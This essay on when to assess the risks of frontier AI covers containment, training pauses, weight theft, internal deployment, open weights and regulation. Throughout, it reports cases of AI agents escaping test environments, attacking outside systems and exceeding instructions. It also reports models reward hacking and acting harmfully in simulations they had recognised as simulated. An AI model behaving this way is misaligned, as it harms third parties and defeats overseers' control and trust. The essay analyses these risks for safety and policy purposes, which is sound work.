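Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and it is probably right. But the other two cases are harder to explain this way. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. OpenAI had meant to keep its models isolated, but they got out. Containment has to be strong enough for the model, so someone needs to estimate what the model can do and tends to do before choosing the containment.

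Running the usual tests sooner may not be enough. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of a problem this severe, and they would probably have missed it earlier too. Nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one. In a simulation of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because those models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

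### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI responded by slowing its training. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation that, as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow". In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

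The Hugging Face incident was only one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing the training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level. If the company had tested for this ability only before release, it would not have had this reason to pause. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training later made a written argument part of the decision to continue a run.

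### The last useful moment during training and tests

To prevent a break-in like the one by Tern's agent (harm 1), the assessment has to come before the first run in which the agent has tools and might reach an outside system. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. They should also check that the exercise is solvable, since agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. Live monitoring can still block an action just before it happens, but someone has to decide in advance which actions to block.

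A model can develop bad tendencies during training, and the best time to deal with them is while the developer still has an earlier copy. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after its staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. They went back to a copy from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks.

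To test what happens if nobody intervenes, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that its monitors or reviewers had found to be vulnerable to cheating. In later simulations, the model attacked outside systems and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Reward hacking is unlikely to be the only cause of the summer's incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim it is. But the experiment is good evidence that faults in training can produce dangerous behaviour in quite different situations.

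### Weights worth stealing

Theft (harm 2) doesn't require the model to misbehave. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that nobody can assure the safety of advanced AI without protecting the models from theft and loss. There is much less public evidence of frontier models being stolen than of agents misbehaving in tests, so the case for early action depends mostly on how bad a theft would be and how long it takes to prepare for one.

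Preparing defences takes months. In early April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

The company therefore has to assess the risk of theft well before the weights become worth stealing. If Tern will reach that point in September and better security takes three months to build, the company has to act on a forecast in June. An assessment in August would be too late, even if the public release isn't until December. The forecast can be rough, since the company only needs to know whether Tern is likely to be valuable to a thief, not exactly what it will be able to do.

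### Use inside the company

A developer's employees may give an agent access to code, computing clusters and the data used to train other models. If the agent does more than it was authorized to do, it can cause damage that customers never see. By April, Anthropic had found that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring. In August it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

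An assessment has to come before the agent gets this access. If the model will help build its successor, the assessment also has to come before its answers become training data, because withdrawing the model afterwards leaves that data in place. Anthropic plans to try a two-week wait before using frontier models in this way, which would leave some time for tests. But two weeks is short compared with the roughly seven months that the January incident went unnoticed.

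Not every developer says that AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said its own progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building successor models a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, because AI may contribute a great deal to progress that would otherwise have slowed.

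Google DeepMind's October report is a good reason not to assume that every company faces a runaway process. It is less relevant to the danger of passing on a fault, which can happen at any speed.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is a release decision, so a developer can wait until shortly before publication to assess this danger, but no later. The assessment has to cover what other people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and allow for better tools and techniques in later years.

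Some harms can still be left until deployment, even when a model's weights are published. An employer can check a hiring tool (harm 4) built on those weights and refuse to use it. But if someone downloads the model to attack a hospital, no one else can later refuse to deploy it.

Keeping the weights secret may not delay the spread of dangerous abilities for long either. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The earlier a developer discovers a dangerous ability, therefore, the longer other people have to strengthen their defences before open-weight models catch up.

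### Ability is not harm

The ability to write malicious software does not by itself hurt anyone, and an evaluator who counted every dangerous skill as a harm would needlessly delay many useful models. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, and the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

How much an ability matters depends on what else the harm requires. People who steal or download a model's weights may already intend harm, so once they have a dangerous model, little may stop them. An agent working inside the company usually has no malicious user, so its skill is dangerous mainly if it also tends to overstep its instructions and has access to something important.

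Suppose training makes Tern very good at biology. As long as the weights are secure and only trusted staff can use the model, the developer can wait until just before release to test how well the public filters stop a novice (harm 3). But it must decide earlier whether Tern's knowledge of biology makes the weights worth stealing.

### Voluntary standards or legal powers?

AISI said in October that several practices for managing risk had fallen behind the technology. Sina Finance's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), a summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that evaluations used to focus on safety at public release, but more autonomous models can create risks during training, internal deployment and evaluation itself. AISI wants to work with the industry to develop best practice that might later inform formal standards, and isn't asking for the power to impose requirements.

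Members of parliament were more sceptical of voluntary cooperation. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether companies' commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when they disagree about a risk. The committee also identified gaps in British law, including weak controls on internal deployment and containment, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible release. It suggested, among other things, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

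The committee is right that a company under commercial pressure may not cooperate when it matters most. But British law can do little about the earliest harms because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers are American or Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could ban a model from sale in Britain, but it would find it much harder to stop a training run in California, and an agent that escaped from a test there could still break into a British company. The committee also wants an international convention, which would fit this problem better but take longer.

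### Assessors inside the company

Another option is to put independent assessors inside the developer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, argues that testing a model through an outside connection reveals too little about how its developer uses and controls it. Embedded assessors would have much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees. They would first assess the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security, and the model's alignment. Charnock and colleagues want this work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

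The escalation route matters most for early harms, since a quarterly report would rarely come in time to prevent a break-in. Even with that route, the assessors would usually depend on the company to stop a training run.

Anthropic has moved towards this arrangement. Johnson reports that it has embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture. It also agreed to let METR separately investigate its incidents, initially for eight weeks, and employees may share confidential information in that investigation.

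### Amodei's proposals

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would add some of the missing authority. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He is open to limits on computing power for research, but prefers blocking a company's training and deployment until it has suitable safeguards, because that rewards companies for making their technology safer. A federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

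Under these ideas, the law would cover several of the early harms, though Congress had passed none of the federal bills on frontier AI by early December. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and developers to stay liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but objects to Amodei's reasoning. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small and that Anthropic can lead rivals towards better practices by example. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, and points out that leading by example also encourages rivals to race.

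### Who pays for early checks, and who gains

Early precautions are expensive. OpenAI's new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, and its expanded monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by an estimated 20 per cent. Precautions can also delay safety research. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and could not resume most of its evaluation work until the end of September.

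Legislating early also risks making the wrong rules. Amodei has written that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so laws written then might have created work without making anyone safer. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The 2026 incidents give legislators real cases to study in cybersecurity, which reduces the risk of making the wrong rules there, but they provide much less evidence about biology.

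Large companies can bear these costs more easily. A 20 per cent monitoring charge grows with the amount of computing a company does, but a start-up with 40 employees cannot move 150 engineers to security. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related criticism of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

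Legislators could reduce this advantage by applying the most expensive duties only to companies whose models have dangerous abilities, and by helping smaller companies use secure test facilities. A start-up that trains a model as dangerous as Anthropic's would still have to protect it, because a stolen model or a runaway agent can do just as much damage when it comes from a small company.
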